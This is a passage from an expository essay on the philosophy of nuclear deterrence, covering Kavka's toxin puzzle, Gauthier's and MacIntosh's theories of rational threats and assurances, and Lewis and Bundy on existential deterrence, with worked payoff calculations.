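Kavka defended step 5 by arguing that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on the agent's reasons for acting. If they were commands to oneself, you could win the prize just by giving the command at midnight. Belief is limited in a similar way. A large reward might make you wish you believed that the moon is hollow, but you could not believe it without evidence. In the puzzle, the prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it.

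The same obstacle can arise in ordinary dealings. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) imagines a farmer who needs a neighbour's help with his harvest next week and could return the favour a week later, just before retiring to Florida. The farmer would gain by sincerely assuring the neighbour that he will help. But if he judges each action only by its consequences from then on, he knows he will have sufficient reason not to help, so he cannot give the assurance sincerely.

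Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, argued that the puzzle raises questions about intending itself, not only about intending rationally. In his counterexample to step 5, a curse makes a man called Ted drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he can choose only whether to drink it intentionally or unintentionally. His intentions also last until he has a sufficient reason to revoke them. Ted can win the million. He will have no good reason to drink, but he will also have no reason to revoke the intention, since he is going to drink anyway. Mele concludes that the rest of us can't form the intention because we believe we won't even try to drink when the time comes. Rudy-Hiller (2019) discusses Ted's case at length in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*

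Rudy-Hiller traces that belief to a more basic one about motives, which he distinguishes from reasons. Reasons justify an action, while motives explain it. People sometimes do things they cannot justify, out of weakness of will for example, and they can intend to do them in advance. On his account, you cannot intend to drink the toxin, because you believe that you will have no motive to drink it tomorrow. This would make it easier to intend to retaliate than to intend to drink, because a defender who sees no justification for retaliating may still expect to want revenge. It might still be irrational for the defender to act on that motive.

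### How deterrence differs from the toxin

In both cases, the reasons for having the intention are not reasons for acting on it. The agent gets the million dollars by intending to drink the toxin and keeps the peace by intending to retaliate, and neither benefit depends on what the agent does afterwards. Kavka made similar points about deterrence in 1978, and he took the toxin puzzle to show that they also apply to unconditional intentions.

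That "if" is also the most obvious difference between the two cases. The afternoon always comes, so anyone who wins the million has to decide whether to drink, but a defender whose intention to retaliate deters an attack never has to decide whether to carry it out. If the chance of an attack is 1%, a defender in the attack game who intends to retaliate has an expected loss of only a tenth of a point from retaliating.

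But you could not form the intention to drink because you foresaw that drinking would gain you nothing, not because the loss was too great. You would willingly have suffered the illness for the money. A defender deciding what to do if attacked has to imagine that the attack has already happened, and retaliating then gains nothing either. As Dworkin points out, forming a conditional intention commits the agent to action and to certain values and purposes, even if the conditions never arise and the intention is never carried out. If step 5 is true of drinking tomorrow, it is hard to see why it would not be true of retaliating if attacked.

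In one respect, the defender is worse off than the drinker in the toxin puzzle. By the afternoon, the drinker has already earned a million dollars by intending to drink, and might feel obliged to drink in return. The defender has to decide whether to fire after the intention to retaliate has failed at its only purpose, which was to deter the attack.

### Holding to a plan without reconsidering

Perhaps the defender could decide in peacetime to retaliate and then not reopen the question. People often stick to plans that they would not adopt afresh, and the philosopher Michael Bratman has explained why this can be reasonable. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for making plans: deliberation takes time, and we need to coordinate with other people and with our later selves. His *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) adds that coordination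 depends on being able to predict what we will do. Plans would help little with this if we kept reconsidering them.

Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, but arrive to find that the tickets cost more than you expected. If you reconsidered, you might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time, and you may have arranged the rest of your evening around the play. If the concert would be only slightly better, switching may not be worth the trouble, and it is reasonable to buy the ticket.

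People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan, so they rely on habits. Bratman assesses these habits by how well they help people satisfy their rational desires in the long run. If a good habit leads you not to reconsider a reasonable plan, carrying out the plan is also reasonable, even if reconsidering would have changed your mind.

Bratman limits this account to avoid a worship of habits. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had accused some utilitarians of a similar "rule-worship" because they would follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good. Bratman therefore holds that an agent must reconsider her plan when it is obvious to her that she would do better to abandon it, even after allowing for the disadvantages of reconsidering, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement.

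The toxin case falls outside that limit. Edward McClennen argued that Bratman's own approach supports drinking. You want the money at midnight, so you have to coordinate with your later self, who faces the vial in the afternoon, and a policy of sticking to such plans would win the million. Nothing unexpected has happened in between, which is normally a good reason to keep a plan. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking is silly, so a reasonable person would reconsider. If you can foresee this at midnight, you still cannot rationally intend to drink.

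Bratman later added a condition about regret. As Rudy-Hiller describes it, an agent may weigh the benefits of merely having an intention if she expects that carrying it out will be rational and that she will not later regret having stuck to it. Someone who drank the toxin when the million dollars was already safe would presumably regret it once he fell ill.

Retaliation in the attack game fails in the same way. The defender knew from the start that retaliating would be worse than holding back, and this is still obvious after the attack. On Bratman's view, a commander with only minutes to decide might reasonably follow the standing plan, but only because the commander cannot tell whether retaliation would achieve anything.

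Bratman suspected that his limit applies only to agents who try to justify each particular act as well as their habits. Someone designing an artificial planner could build in whichever strategy for reconsidering plans worked best in the long run, possibly McClennen's.

### Implanting a desire to retaliate

A defender with no reason to retaliate might try to give itself one. Lewis thought it could be rational to form an intention that it would be irrational to carry out, but he raised a difficulty for this view in a footnote. An intention seems to be some compound of belief and desire about your own future actions, so you cannot implant one in yourself just by muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice. You would have to implant a desire that would motivate you to fulfil the intention, and fulfilling it would then satisfy that desire. It seems to follow that anyone who formed the intention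 to retaliate would thereby make retaliating rational, and the paradox would disappear.

Lewis replied that the new desire might not fit with the agent's other desires. Retaliating would then be rational only in the minimal sense of satisfying one desire, without serving the agent's desires as a whole.

In the attack game, whether the defender can make retaliation rational by implanting a desire for revenge depends on this idea of coherence. If the desire is worth 20 points and we simply add it to the payoffs, we get the vengeful defender, for whom retaliation is the best option. To call that retaliation irrational, Lewis needs a test that can discount a desire, however strong, because it clashes with the others, and his footnote does not supply one. An attacker has little reason to care about that test, because a desire strong enough to make the defender fire makes the threat credible whether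 or not it coheres with anything else.

Other philosophers doubted that an agent could have such an intention and still be fully rational. Kroon reports an argument that Daniel Farrell published in 1992, after dismissing Kavka's own argument as obscure and "much too facile". When someone does what she knows to be irrational, Farrell said, we call her less than rational because she was willing to do it. Someone who only intends to do it is already willing, so she is less than rational too, even if the occasion never comes. He added that if such a commitment lasted undiminished until the time for action, and nothing else changed, the agent would act on it.

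Farrell's argument counts against the view that a fully rational agent can adopt a deterrent intention at will and remain fully rational as long as nobody attacks. It does not show that forming the intention would be a mistake. Lewis could agree that the defender does the rational thing by becoming less than fully rational. According to Kroon, Lewis said in conversation that he would clearly deny full rationality to such a defender only if the standards for it were very high.

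### Anger and the fragility of rationality

Kroon thinks a fully rational agent can intend to retaliate. In Kroon's view, Farrell and Kavka both overlook that an agent forming a conditional intention has to imagine the condition coming true, and that imagining it can affect her.

Kroon finds one argument much more plausible than the others. According to this argument, a rational agent who decides in advance what to do after an attack must reason from commitments she holds now. She supposes that the attack has happened, sees that retaliating would only add to the misery, and decides against it. Kroon objects that this leaves out her emotions. When she imagines being attacked after everything she has done to prevent it, she becomes angry. While she is absorbed in that thought, she no longer cares much about anyone's best interests and chooses revenge, though she knows that choosing it in reality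 would be irrational.

Kroon uses the angry defender to try to repair the example of Smith, who left herself liable to psychotic violence because it frightened attackers off. Unlike Smith, who could not recognise herself in her future rampage, the defender can recognise herself in the avenger she imagines, whose rage comes from attachments she has now. She therefore keeps her weapons and makes sure that long reviews and delays would not hinder their use. Her enemies can see this. To attack her, they would have to bet that she would stay rational after her country was destroyed, and Kroon thinks that is a bad bet because rationality is fragile.

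One objection is that people are poor judges of how they would react. Someone may feel brave while watching a violent film but behave differently in a real fight. Kroon accepts that this is a problem, especially for threats made on behalf of allies. He thinks it always weakened the American promise to avenge a nuclear attack on Western Europe, because anger on someone else's behalf may fade on cool reflection. People are much less likely to be detached when their own country is attacked.

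Another objection concerns two defenders with the same state of mind, only one of whom is attacked. That defender retaliates, which is irrational. It seems odd that only the other was fully rational, but Kroon accepts this and puts it down to luck. Farrell would say that both were willing to act irrationally all along, and calling the difference luck does not answer that objection.

Kroon's account of what the defender expects also contains a tension. The defender treats her imagined revenge as a fair guide to what she would do, but Kroon also says that if she is truly rational, she will not retaliate when the attack comes, and that she would prefer not to. That sounds more like foreseeing that she might lose control than intending to retaliate. Similarly, a man can know that he may lose his temper at a family dinner, and be glad that his relatives know it too, without intending to lose it.

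Kroon also argues that even if this state of mind is not a rational intention, it may be all that a serious threat requires, since the defender has planned for her own anger and her enemies have reason to fear it. In his experience, supporters of deterrence who are not philosophers rarely talk about conditional intentions. This position is stronger because it doesn't require showing that a rational agent can intend what she knows would be pointless. But it assumes that an attack might make the defender too angry to calculate. The attack game excludes this possibility, since its payoffs already include any desire for revenge and the defender always chooses the higher payoff.

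## If deterrence fails, is it rational to retaliate?

Kroon's defender fires because anger overrides calculation. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier made the bolder claim that even a calm defender who wants no revenge and knows that firing will only add to the harm can be rational in firing.

Gauthier and Kavka agreed that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. Kavka thought retaliating would be irrational, and concluded that a rational defender could not simply decide to intend it. Gauthier argued instead that forming the intention is rational because it prevents attacks, so retaliating must be rational too.

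### How an intention might make an act rational

In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh reconstructs Gauthier's argument that retaliating is rational. An act is rational if it has the highest expected utility of any act available. Forming an intention is an act, and if intending to retaliate makes an attack much less likely, forming that intention has the highest expected utility and is therefore rational. But the intention deters only if the enemy expects the defender to act on it, and a rational, well-informed defender will retaliate only if retaliating is rational, so retaliating must be rational too.

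As MacIntosh points out, this looks like wishful thinking. It would help the defender if retaliation were rational, but that does not make it so. Gauthier responded by revising the idea of rational choice. On the usual view, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility on every occasion. Such an agent cannot deter anyone in the attack game. Gauthier's agent first picks the disposition with the highest expected utility, and then acts from it. This agent can deter, so anyone who could become one would have good reason to. On this view, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Since the defender already knew that deterrence might fail, its failure gives no new reason to reconsider.

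The condition for adopting the intention takes only a little algebra. Score no attack as 1, an attack that the defender answers as 0, and an attack that it leaves unanswered as *u*, somewhere in between. Let *x* be the probability of an attack if the defender has the intention, and *y* the probability if it does not. A defender with the intention gets 1 if no attack comes and 0 if one does, so its expected utility is 1 − *x*. A defender without the intention gets 1 with probability 1 − *y* and *u* with probability *y*, which comes to 1 − *y*(1 − *u*). The intention is therefore worth adopting when

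*x* < *y*(1 − *u*).

In the attack game, the defender's payoff of −100 for an unanswered attack is one eleventh of the way from −110 to 0, so *u* is about 0.09. If the chance of an attack is 0.5 without the intention to retaliate, the intention is worth having as long as it lowers that chance below about 0.45. The intention needs only a slight deterrent effect to be worth having when the defender would lose nearly everything in the attack anyway.

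A threat to start a nuclear war has to deter attacks much more reliably. For the protector that would lose 30 points if it lost its ally and 1000 in a nuclear war, *u* is 0.97. If the chance of an attack on the ally is 0.5 without the threat, the threat has to reduce it to below 0.015.

The formula assumes that a defender who intends to retaliate will certainly do so. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a precommitment guaranteed this. Gauthier's defender, however, is free to hold fire after the attack and is supposed to choose to retaliate.

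### Lewis's two verdicts

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis said he admired Gauthier's paper and disagreed with only one small but vital part of it, the inference from the rationality of an intention to the rationality of acting on it. He also rejected the opposite inference, and judged forming the intention and acting on it separately, as he had in the moral paradox.

Gauthier thought this inconsistent. In the conference draft that Lewis quotes, he wrote that someone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Lewis asked why not, since his two judgements were about two different actions. Gauthier had also said that calling an action irrational means saying it should not be performed. Lewis accepted this definition and concluded that the defender should form the intention but should not retaliate. He added that, sadly, the first action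 might cause the second.

Lewis's reply answers the charge of inconsistency. Gauthier can derive a contradiction only by assuming that anyone who endorses an intention must also endorse acting on it, and Lewis denies this. After an attack, both philosophers would tell a commander in a shelter that it had been right to intend to fire. Gauthier, on his 1984 view, would conclude that the commander should therefore fire, while Lewis would advise against it.

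The drawback of Lewis's view is that a defender who accepts it knows this advice in advance, so she has to form an intention to retaliate while believing that she ought to abandon it if she is attacked. Kavka shared both of Lewis's verdicts. According to MacIntosh, he concluded that the defender is less than fully rational whatever she does. She needlessly invites an attack if she lacks the intention, and is ready to do something irrational if she has it. If she has it and doesn't retaliate when attacked, she goes against an intention that it was rational for her to have.

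### Whether the disposition survives the attack

Gauthier's principles may not support retaliation. In *Gauthier on Deterrence*, the philosopher Mark Vorobej (1986) considered two nations in the same position as the players in the attack game. Before an attack, the defender's best disposition is to retaliate. After one, by MacIntosh's account of Vorobej's argument, the best disposition is to hold fire, because there is nothing left to deter. If a rational agent acts from whichever disposition is best to have, the defender should now drop the disposition to retaliate. Retaliating is then irrational by Gauthier's own standard. Since Gauthier held that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, forming the intention to retaliate was irrational too.

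The condition derived above gives the same result. Once the attack has happened, its probability is 1 whatever the defender intends, so *x* and *y* are both 1. The intention would be worth having only if 1 were less than 1 − *u*, which is impossible.

Gauthier had anticipated this objection. He argued that the defender had already allowed for the chance of failure when she adopted the disposition, so considering it again after the attack would count it twice. MacIntosh replies that nothing is counted twice, because the defender is weighing different prospects after the attack. In the original calculation, she weighed a good chance of deterring the enemy against a small chance of having to retaliate. After the attack, the chance of deterring is gone and the harm of retaliating is certain unless she changes her mind.

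Gauthier could require a disposition that the defender cannot drop. It would then work like a machine inside her head, and installing it might well be rational. But he wanted retaliation to be a free and rational choice made after the attack. MacIntosh compares the defender to a man who puts slow poison in someone's soup and repents once the victim has drunk it, when there is no antidote. He killed the victim freely, but he made that choice before the soup was gone. Similarly, a defender with an irremovable disposition made her choice before the attack.

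### Keeping an assurance and carrying out a threat

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence, which he admitted was "personally somewhat embarrassing". He still thought that rational agents could bind themselves to act against their later interests, but only within limits.

Gauthier's new theory starts from the farmer who needs a neighbour's help with the harvest before retiring to Florida. In a variant of the story, Gauthier scores the farmer's outcomes as 5 if each harvests alone, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if the farmer takes the help and gives none back. The farmer cannot plan to get the 10, because he cannot sincerely promise help while planning to withhold it. His best available plan from the start is to give his word and keep it, for 8. Gauthier takes this as the farmer's reason for keeping his word, even though breaking it would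 gain him 2 more points once the neighbour has helped.

This does not apply to every commitment. If you rashly promise to meet someone for no important purpose, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for a crucial interview, it is rational to break the promise. Gauthier first considers saying that only commitments it was rational to make are binding, but this would excuse people from too many commitments. Suppose you offer $100 for something whose owner would have taken $50. Your offer was a mistake, since you could have offered less. If that mistake entitled you not to pay, nobody who knew how you reasoned would sell you anything.

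So he has the agent compare how well her life will go if she keeps the commitment with how well it would have gone if she had never made one. If keeping it leaves her at least as well off, she should keep it, even if she could now do better by breaking it. If keeping it leaves her worse off, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best from now on. The $100 purchase passes this test if the object is worth that much to you, but the rash promise fails it.

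In the toxin puzzle, this test favours drinking, because a million dollars and a day's illness leave you better off than if you had never formed the intention to drink. Gauthier thought it mad "not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". For people who find drinking mad, he described another way of winning the money. You could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted that as proof of your intention, the million dollars would be worth a miserable night. Deciding to drink would be better still, because you would get the money without the discomfort of that night.

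The couch example does not settle the matter. Someone who thinks drinking irrational can agree that being strapped down would be worthwhile, because she would make that choice before the money arrives. Gauthier recognises this reply but objects that it leaves a rational agent trying to outwit her own rationality.

Threats do worse under the test, as Gauthier shows with another pair of farmers, whose farms share a lane to the public road. The farmer at the far end decides to stop helping to maintain the shared stretch, reasoning that the nearer farmer needs it and will maintain it alone. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than doing all the maintenance himself, as he would have done had he never made the threat. So it isn't rational to carry out the threat, and if he is rational and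 foresees this, he cannot sincerely make it.

The table compares the four cases. A commitment passes the test if the middle column of outcomes is at least as good as the first.

| Case | No commitment | Commitment made and kept | Commitment made and broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Toxin | No money, no illness | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| Lane, after the threat fails | A lane, and all the work | No usable lane | A lane, and all the work |
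| Attack game, after an attack | −100 | −110 | −100 |

An agent has to keep an assurance once it has worked, as the farmer does after the neighbour has helped, but has to carry out a threat only when it has failed. Gauthier came to think that he had overlooked the significance of this difference in 1984. Even if the defender judged the risk of failure correctly, she now knows that making the threat did not benefit her. Gauthier could no longer see how carrying it out would serve her aim.

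This argument also rules out some assurances. Suppose there is a 20% chance that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. His expected score from giving and keeping an unconditional assurance is 6.4 (80% of 8), more than the 5 he gets by harvesting alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with 0, so under the test he should break it. He can therefore sincerely offer only to help if things turn out well. The neighbour would reject that offer, since refusing scores 9 and accepting has an expected score of only 8. The farmer loses a bargain that would have been good for both of them. Gauthier saw that his 1984 theory would have allowed this bargain, but he did not return to that theory.

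### Policies of threatening and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier did not want to conclude that threats are always irrational. A firm might have a policy of starting a price war whenever a competitor cuts its prices. A particular price war may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But under Gauthier's test, because the firm is carrying out a policy, it should compare its position with the one it would have been in without the policy. If the policy has brought in 50 by deterring other competitors and this price war costs 20, the firm is still 30 ahead, so it is rational to fight.

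He applies the same reasoning to an agent with a general policy of making threats and carrying them out. A failed threat may leave her worse off than if she had not made it, but still better off than if she had never adopted the policy. She can therefore sincerely make threats that she could not sincerely make if she judged each one separately.

Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if, should it fail, the agent would have to bring utter disaster on herself to carry it out. Making such a threat might still have the highest expected utility if the chance of failure is small enough. But if it did fail, carrying it out would be irrational, because it would leave her worse off than if she had never threatened anyone. Since she can foresee this, no policy that she could rationally and sincerely adopt can include such a threat. Gauthier, who had earlier defended nuclear deterrence, acknowledged that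 rational deterrence was more limited than he had thought.

He also suspected that fully rational people might not make threats to each other, because the rational response to someone with a policy of threatening may be a policy of resisting. Assurances don't have this problem, since both sides gain from them.

### MacIntosh's objections

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that both of Gauthier's theories fail. His first objection, which he calls the reversion problem, extends Vorobej's argument to assurances. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer still wants what he always wanted, and the intention that now serves him best is to break his word. The neighbour can foresee this and so will not help. MacIntosh concludes that both theories recommend the same acts as the orthodox view they were meant to replace.

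This objection is stronger against the 1984 theory. The 1994 test allows the farmer only acts that fit his earlier assurance, which rules out forming a new intention to cheat. MacIntosh can still ask why a farmer who cares only about his own harvest should keep applying the test once the neighbour has gone home.

MacIntosh also questions the line between assurances and threats. The farmer knowingly gives up 2 points by keeping his word, the difference between 10 and 8, while the defender in the attack game gives up 10 by retaliating. If a rational agent can give up 2 points, MacIntosh sees giving up 10 as different only in degree. Unlike the defender, the farmer is still better off than if he had never committed himself. But if a defender refuses to threaten so that she won't regret a failed threat, she may be trading an unlikely disaster for a nearly certain one, because the enemy will attack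 without the threat. MacIntosh finds it hard to say which of Gauthier's two theories is more intuitive.

His main objection to the 1994 theory is that it gives conflicting advice. Suppose the defender could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. If she refuses, the enemy will probably attack, so the theory favours the brainwashing. But the brainwashing would give her an intention that the theory rules out, so the theory also rules out the brainwashing. Gauthier could reply that the defender would then want to retaliate, and that retaliating would not leave her worse off, judged by her new desires. The theory rules out the intention only if we keep judging it by her old desires.

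MacIntosh argues that a defender who wants above all to minimize harm should change her desires. She should still want this in every other case, but after an attack she had tried to deter, she should want retaliation more. Her original desire justifies the change, because the change makes an attack less likely, and her new desire justifies retaliating if an attack comes anyway. She always does what best serves the desires she has at the time. After an attack, she has no reason to return to her original desire, because doing so would prevent the retaliation she now wants.

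In the attack game, this turns the defender into the vengeful one. Lewis had worried that an implanted desire might not cohere with the agent's other desires. MacIntosh replies in *Retaliation Rationalized* that the defender must revise her whole ranking of outcomes, so that no older desire outweighs the new one. He adds in the later paper that she wants to retaliate only against an enemy whom the threat made less likely to attack. If she discovers that nothing could have influenced this enemy, she has no reason to fire.

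It is doubtful that anyone could make this change at will. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational agent would need no brainwashing or pills, because her desires would change by themselves as soon as the change became useful. He compares this to the way her beliefs change with the evidence and the way she comes to want the means to her ends. But beliefs do not change merely because changing them would be useful. The comparison with means also fails, because someone who wants a train ticket only to visit a friend stops wanting it when the friend cancels, while the desire to retaliate has to last after deterrence, the reason for acquiring it, has failed.

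### Judging acts or judging plans

MacIntosh sorts these theories by what they evaluate first: acts in the orthodox view, intentions in Gauthier's 1984 theory, an intention together with the act that fulfils it in Gauthier's 1994 theory, and aims in MacIntosh's own theory. On all four theories, holding fire after an attack in the original game has better consequences than retaliating. They differ on whether this determines which choice is rational.

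The case for judging whole plans is that people who judge every act separately do worse by their own standards. They harvest alone and never win the million. An orthodox theorist can admit this and say that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier thought this position was consistent but rested on a false comparison between action and belief. A well-supported belief can still be false, because truth is a standard outside our methods of forming beliefs. If individual acts had a similar standard, namely having the best consequences from now on, then a way of reasoning that sometimes failed to meet it would be mistaken, however useful. Gauthier denied that acts have such a standard. He held that the best way of reasoning is the one that makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible, and that a rational act is whatever that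 way of reasoning recommends.

The case for judging acts is strongest after deterrence has failed, because the defender knows that the plan has not worked and can still avoid making things worse. In 1994, Gauthier criticized his own earlier theory on these grounds, objecting that an agent who followed it would persist in a course that she could see was leading her to disaster. But he also admitted that, under his new theory, an agent might need to make an apocalyptic threat to save herself and be unable to make it. He concluded that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's life will seem to go best from every point in time.

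Anyone who judges plans must also decide what a single plan includes. In the attack game, the defender makes one threat, it fails at once, and by Gauthier's test the defender should not retaliate. Suppose instead that the threat has kept the peace for forty years, that each year of peace was worth 2 points, and that without the threat the enemy would have attacked at the start. If the enemy attacks now and the defender retaliates, the defender's total is 80 − 110, or −30. Without the threat, it would have been −100. The defender is still better off than if it had never made the threat, so by the same test it should retaliate, even though holding fire would give it a total of −20.

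Gauthier did not discuss this case, and his ban on apocalyptic threats may not cover it, because the enemy's attack does nearly all the damage and retaliation adds only 10 points. The defender is then in the same position as someone in the toxin puzzle who already has the million. The defender has already had the forty years of peace, and firing would mean carrying out the threat that secured them.

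## Would real retaliation be pointless, and must it be certain?

Gauthier, MacIntosh and their critics argued about a defender who knows that firing back would only make things worse. In the attack game, the defender knows this from the payoffs. Lewis thought that no real commander could know it, and that the paradox, though entertaining for philosophers, had nothing to do with the deterrence the United States practised. The game's attacker is also unrealistic in being certain that the defender won't fire back. A real attacker would have some doubt, and a little doubt may be enough to deter it.

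### What a commander would know after an attack

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis imagines an American president just after a large nuclear attack. The president would know that there had been many explosions, and roughly where some of them were, but would have trouble finding out how powerful they were or whether each had gone off in the air or on the ground. The president probably would not know which way the wind was blowing the fallout. Some people predicted that economic collapse, despair, anarchy and plague would kill more people than the explosions, but nobody could say whether they were right. The president would therefore be far from knowing whether there was still a country to protect.

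The enemy would probably have kept some weapons back, which a counterattack might destroy. A limited strike might stop the war before everything was lost. It might also be useful to destroy the forces and resources that would let the enemy dominate the postwar world. But surrender might be better than any of these, and a counterattack might provoke further strikes. Lewis concluded that launching a counterattack might well be right, both rationally and morally, as the best gamble available.

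Lewis judged whether the president's choice was "right" by what the president could know, not by how it turned out. Suppose you have locked the only supply of antitoxin in a safe during an epidemic and forgotten the combination. Dialing the correct number would be best, but you don't know it, so the sensible choice is to look for a safecracker, even if that takes a week. Missile crews would know even less than the president, but Lewis thought they would be right to obey an order to fire, because it would come from someone with similar aims and somewhat better information.

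This argument relies on consequences, and Lewis admitted that a counterattack would massacre vast numbers of innocent people. He thought it was wrong to judge acts only by their consequences in everyday ethics, but right when the stakes were high enough. Not everyone who weighs consequences would agree with him about this case. Kavka's nation N, for example, judged that no postwar benefit could justify the slaughter.

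Retaliation can also be irrational even if nobody knows it to be useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender has 40 points left to lose after the attack, and that the enemy's remaining weapons have a 50% chance of destroying them. The defender loses 10 points by firing back, as in the attack game. If a counterattack cut the 50% chance to 10%, it would save 16 points on average, for a net gain of 6. If it provoked the enemy and raised the chance to 70%, the defender would lose another 8 points on average, for a net loss of 18. The president should therefore fire only if the counterattack is at least 75% likely to help, and should hold fire with no idea which outcome is more likely.

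Lewis could accept this, since he claimed only that a counterattack might be right, depending on how things looked at the time. But then his argument shows only that retaliation would not always be pointless, and that an attacker could not work out beforehand whether it would be.

### The all-out threat in the background

If American commanders intend to counterattack only if it would be right, and only in the right way, they intend nothing wrong, and neither the moral nor the rational paradox arises. Kavka and Kenny objected that a worse threat must back up this one. Even if both sides kept to limited strikes at first, the United States would surely answer an all-out attack on its cities with one of its own. That response would be useless vengeance, and perhaps only the fear of it would keep a war limited.

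Lewis agreed that an all-out reply could never be right, but doubted that anyone intended one. The president could not recognise an all-out attack, because no one could tell whether the enemy had anything left to fire. The counterattack might achieve nothing, but the president would launch it hoping it would serve a purpose.

American war plans included "massive attack options". Lewis warned against inferring intentions from plans, since military planners produce many options that nobody means to use. The enemy knew about these plans and presumably found them frightening, so they helped to deter it anyway. Lewis's argument works only if commanders would not use the plans. If they probably would, Kavka's test for group intentions implies that the country intends all-out retaliation.

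Lewis added that if he was wrong about American intentions, and commanders did mean to fire uselessly, they would be wicked and dangerous and the country should remove them. But there would still be no paradox, because they would have been wrong to form that intention in the first place. The paradox arises only if deterrence needs the intention, and Lewis thought the threat of a useful counterattack provided "deterrence galore". Even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would destroy much else, because the Soviet Union had not placed its missiles well away from other things it valued.

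Lewis noticed that strategists who planned to fight and win nuclear wars shared his view that retaliation should serve a purpose. But they were confident that a well-armed country could achieve something like victory. Lewis distrusted optimistic and pessimistic predictions alike, and thought only that nobody could rule out an outcome better than total destruction.

### How likely retaliation has to be

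Lewis's second answer depends on whether a threat that the defender might not carry out is enough to deter. Suppose the attacker gains *G* if the defender does not retaliate and loses *L* if it does, and let *p* be the chance of retaliation. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, and its payoff from leaving the defender alone is 0. Attacking is therefore the worse choice when (1 − *p*)*G* is less than *pL*, which is the same as

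*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

In the attack game, *G* is 10 and *L* is 1000, so the threshold is 10/1010, or about 1%. Attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker is more than 99% sure that the defender won't retaliate.

Raising *L* to a million, which made no difference in the original game, now lowers the threshold to about one in 100,000. Sufficiently destructive weapons can therefore deter an attack even if they are very unlikely to be used in retaliation.

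The formula gives the amount of doubt needed to deter an attack, but not a reason for the attacker to have any. In the attack game the attacker has none, so *p* is zero. Doubt could arise if the attacker cannot tell whether the defender would see a counterattack as useful or would want revenge. The attacker may also fear that the weapons would go off without anyone deciding to fire them, a possibility that Schelling turned into a strategy.

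### Existential deterrence

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that real governments always have enough of this doubt. He called the result existential deterrence, which comes from the existence of nuclear arsenals and uncertainty about their use, whatever the declared policy. In Lewis's account of Bundy's argument, the great safeguard against nuclear adventures is that all sides are vividly aware of how little anyone knows about what would happen in a nuclear war. Lewis added that a country could threaten worse than it intended, because its enemy could not know its intentions or be sure that it would not do worse in anger.

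If Bundy was right, a government can deter an attack without resolving to do anything pointless or wicked. It only needs weapons that would survive the attack, because the enemy will imagine how they might be used.

Kavka agreed that the nuclear powers of his day were very cautious, but he was less willing to rely on that caution. The mere possibility of nuclear retaliation might deter some leaders, while others might attack whenever they calculated the slightest advantage. He wanted a policy that would also work against reckless leaders who might come to power later, perhaps when every alternative to war looked bleak. A government could wait until such a leader appeared before switching to a harsher threat, but it might recognise the danger too late, as the Western democracies had with Hitler.

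Kavka tested this worry on a policy he called Scrupulous Retaliation, which resembles the one Lewis recommended. A country with this policy would answer a nuclear attack only with limited strikes on military and economic targets far from cities. If it announced the policy, the enemy could move its most valuable assets into cities to protect them. If leaders adopted the policy secretly, missile crews and citizens would still support what they believed was a threat of unrestricted retaliation. If the milder threat made war more likely, the policy might lead to more civilian deaths on both sides. Kavka concluded that we do not know whether the paradox applies to nuclear deterrence.

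A milder threat can deter as well as a harsher one, or better, however, because the defender may be more likely to carry it out. Suppose an attacker sees either a 2% chance of a pointless all-out reply that would do it 1000 points of damage, or a 30% chance of a useful limited reply that would do it 200. Its expected loss is 20 points in the first case and 60 in the second. Kavka's objection is strongest when the attacker would hardly mind a limited reply.

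Lewis thought history supported him. He believed the American arsenal of the late 1940s, though puny by later standards, had deterred Stalin, and he saw no reason to think Stalin's successors were bolder. But the fact that Stalin didn't attack doesn't show what stopped him, or whether he wanted to attack at all.

### Attackers who are harder to deter

Frightening the other side in a crisis can make it harder to deter, because a government that expects to be struck first may attack even if it thinks retaliation very likely. Suppose it believes there is a 50% chance that its enemy is about to strike, and that it would lose 1000 points if that happened. Waiting now has an expected payoff of −500 instead of 0, so the probability of retaliation needed to deter it rises from about 1% to (10 + 500)/(10 + 1000), or about 50%. If it is certain that the strike is coming, no threat of retaliation can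 make waiting the better choice, because it expects to lose 1000 points anyway.

An attacker may also hope to destroy the defender's weapons before they can be used. If it is 90% sure of doing so, a defender that would certainly fire any surviving weapons still poses a 10% risk of retaliation, which is well above the threshold. But if the attacker thinks the defender has only a 5% chance of firing even when it can, the risk falls to 0.5%, and attacking becomes worthwhile. A defender whose will is in doubt therefore depends more on forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines.

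Both calculations use the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, which may be wrong. An attacker that estimates the chance at 0.5% when it is really 5% will attack, and will probably escape retaliation. Nobody has experience from which to estimate such small chances, and leaders who want a war have a motive to underestimate them.

### Letters of last resort

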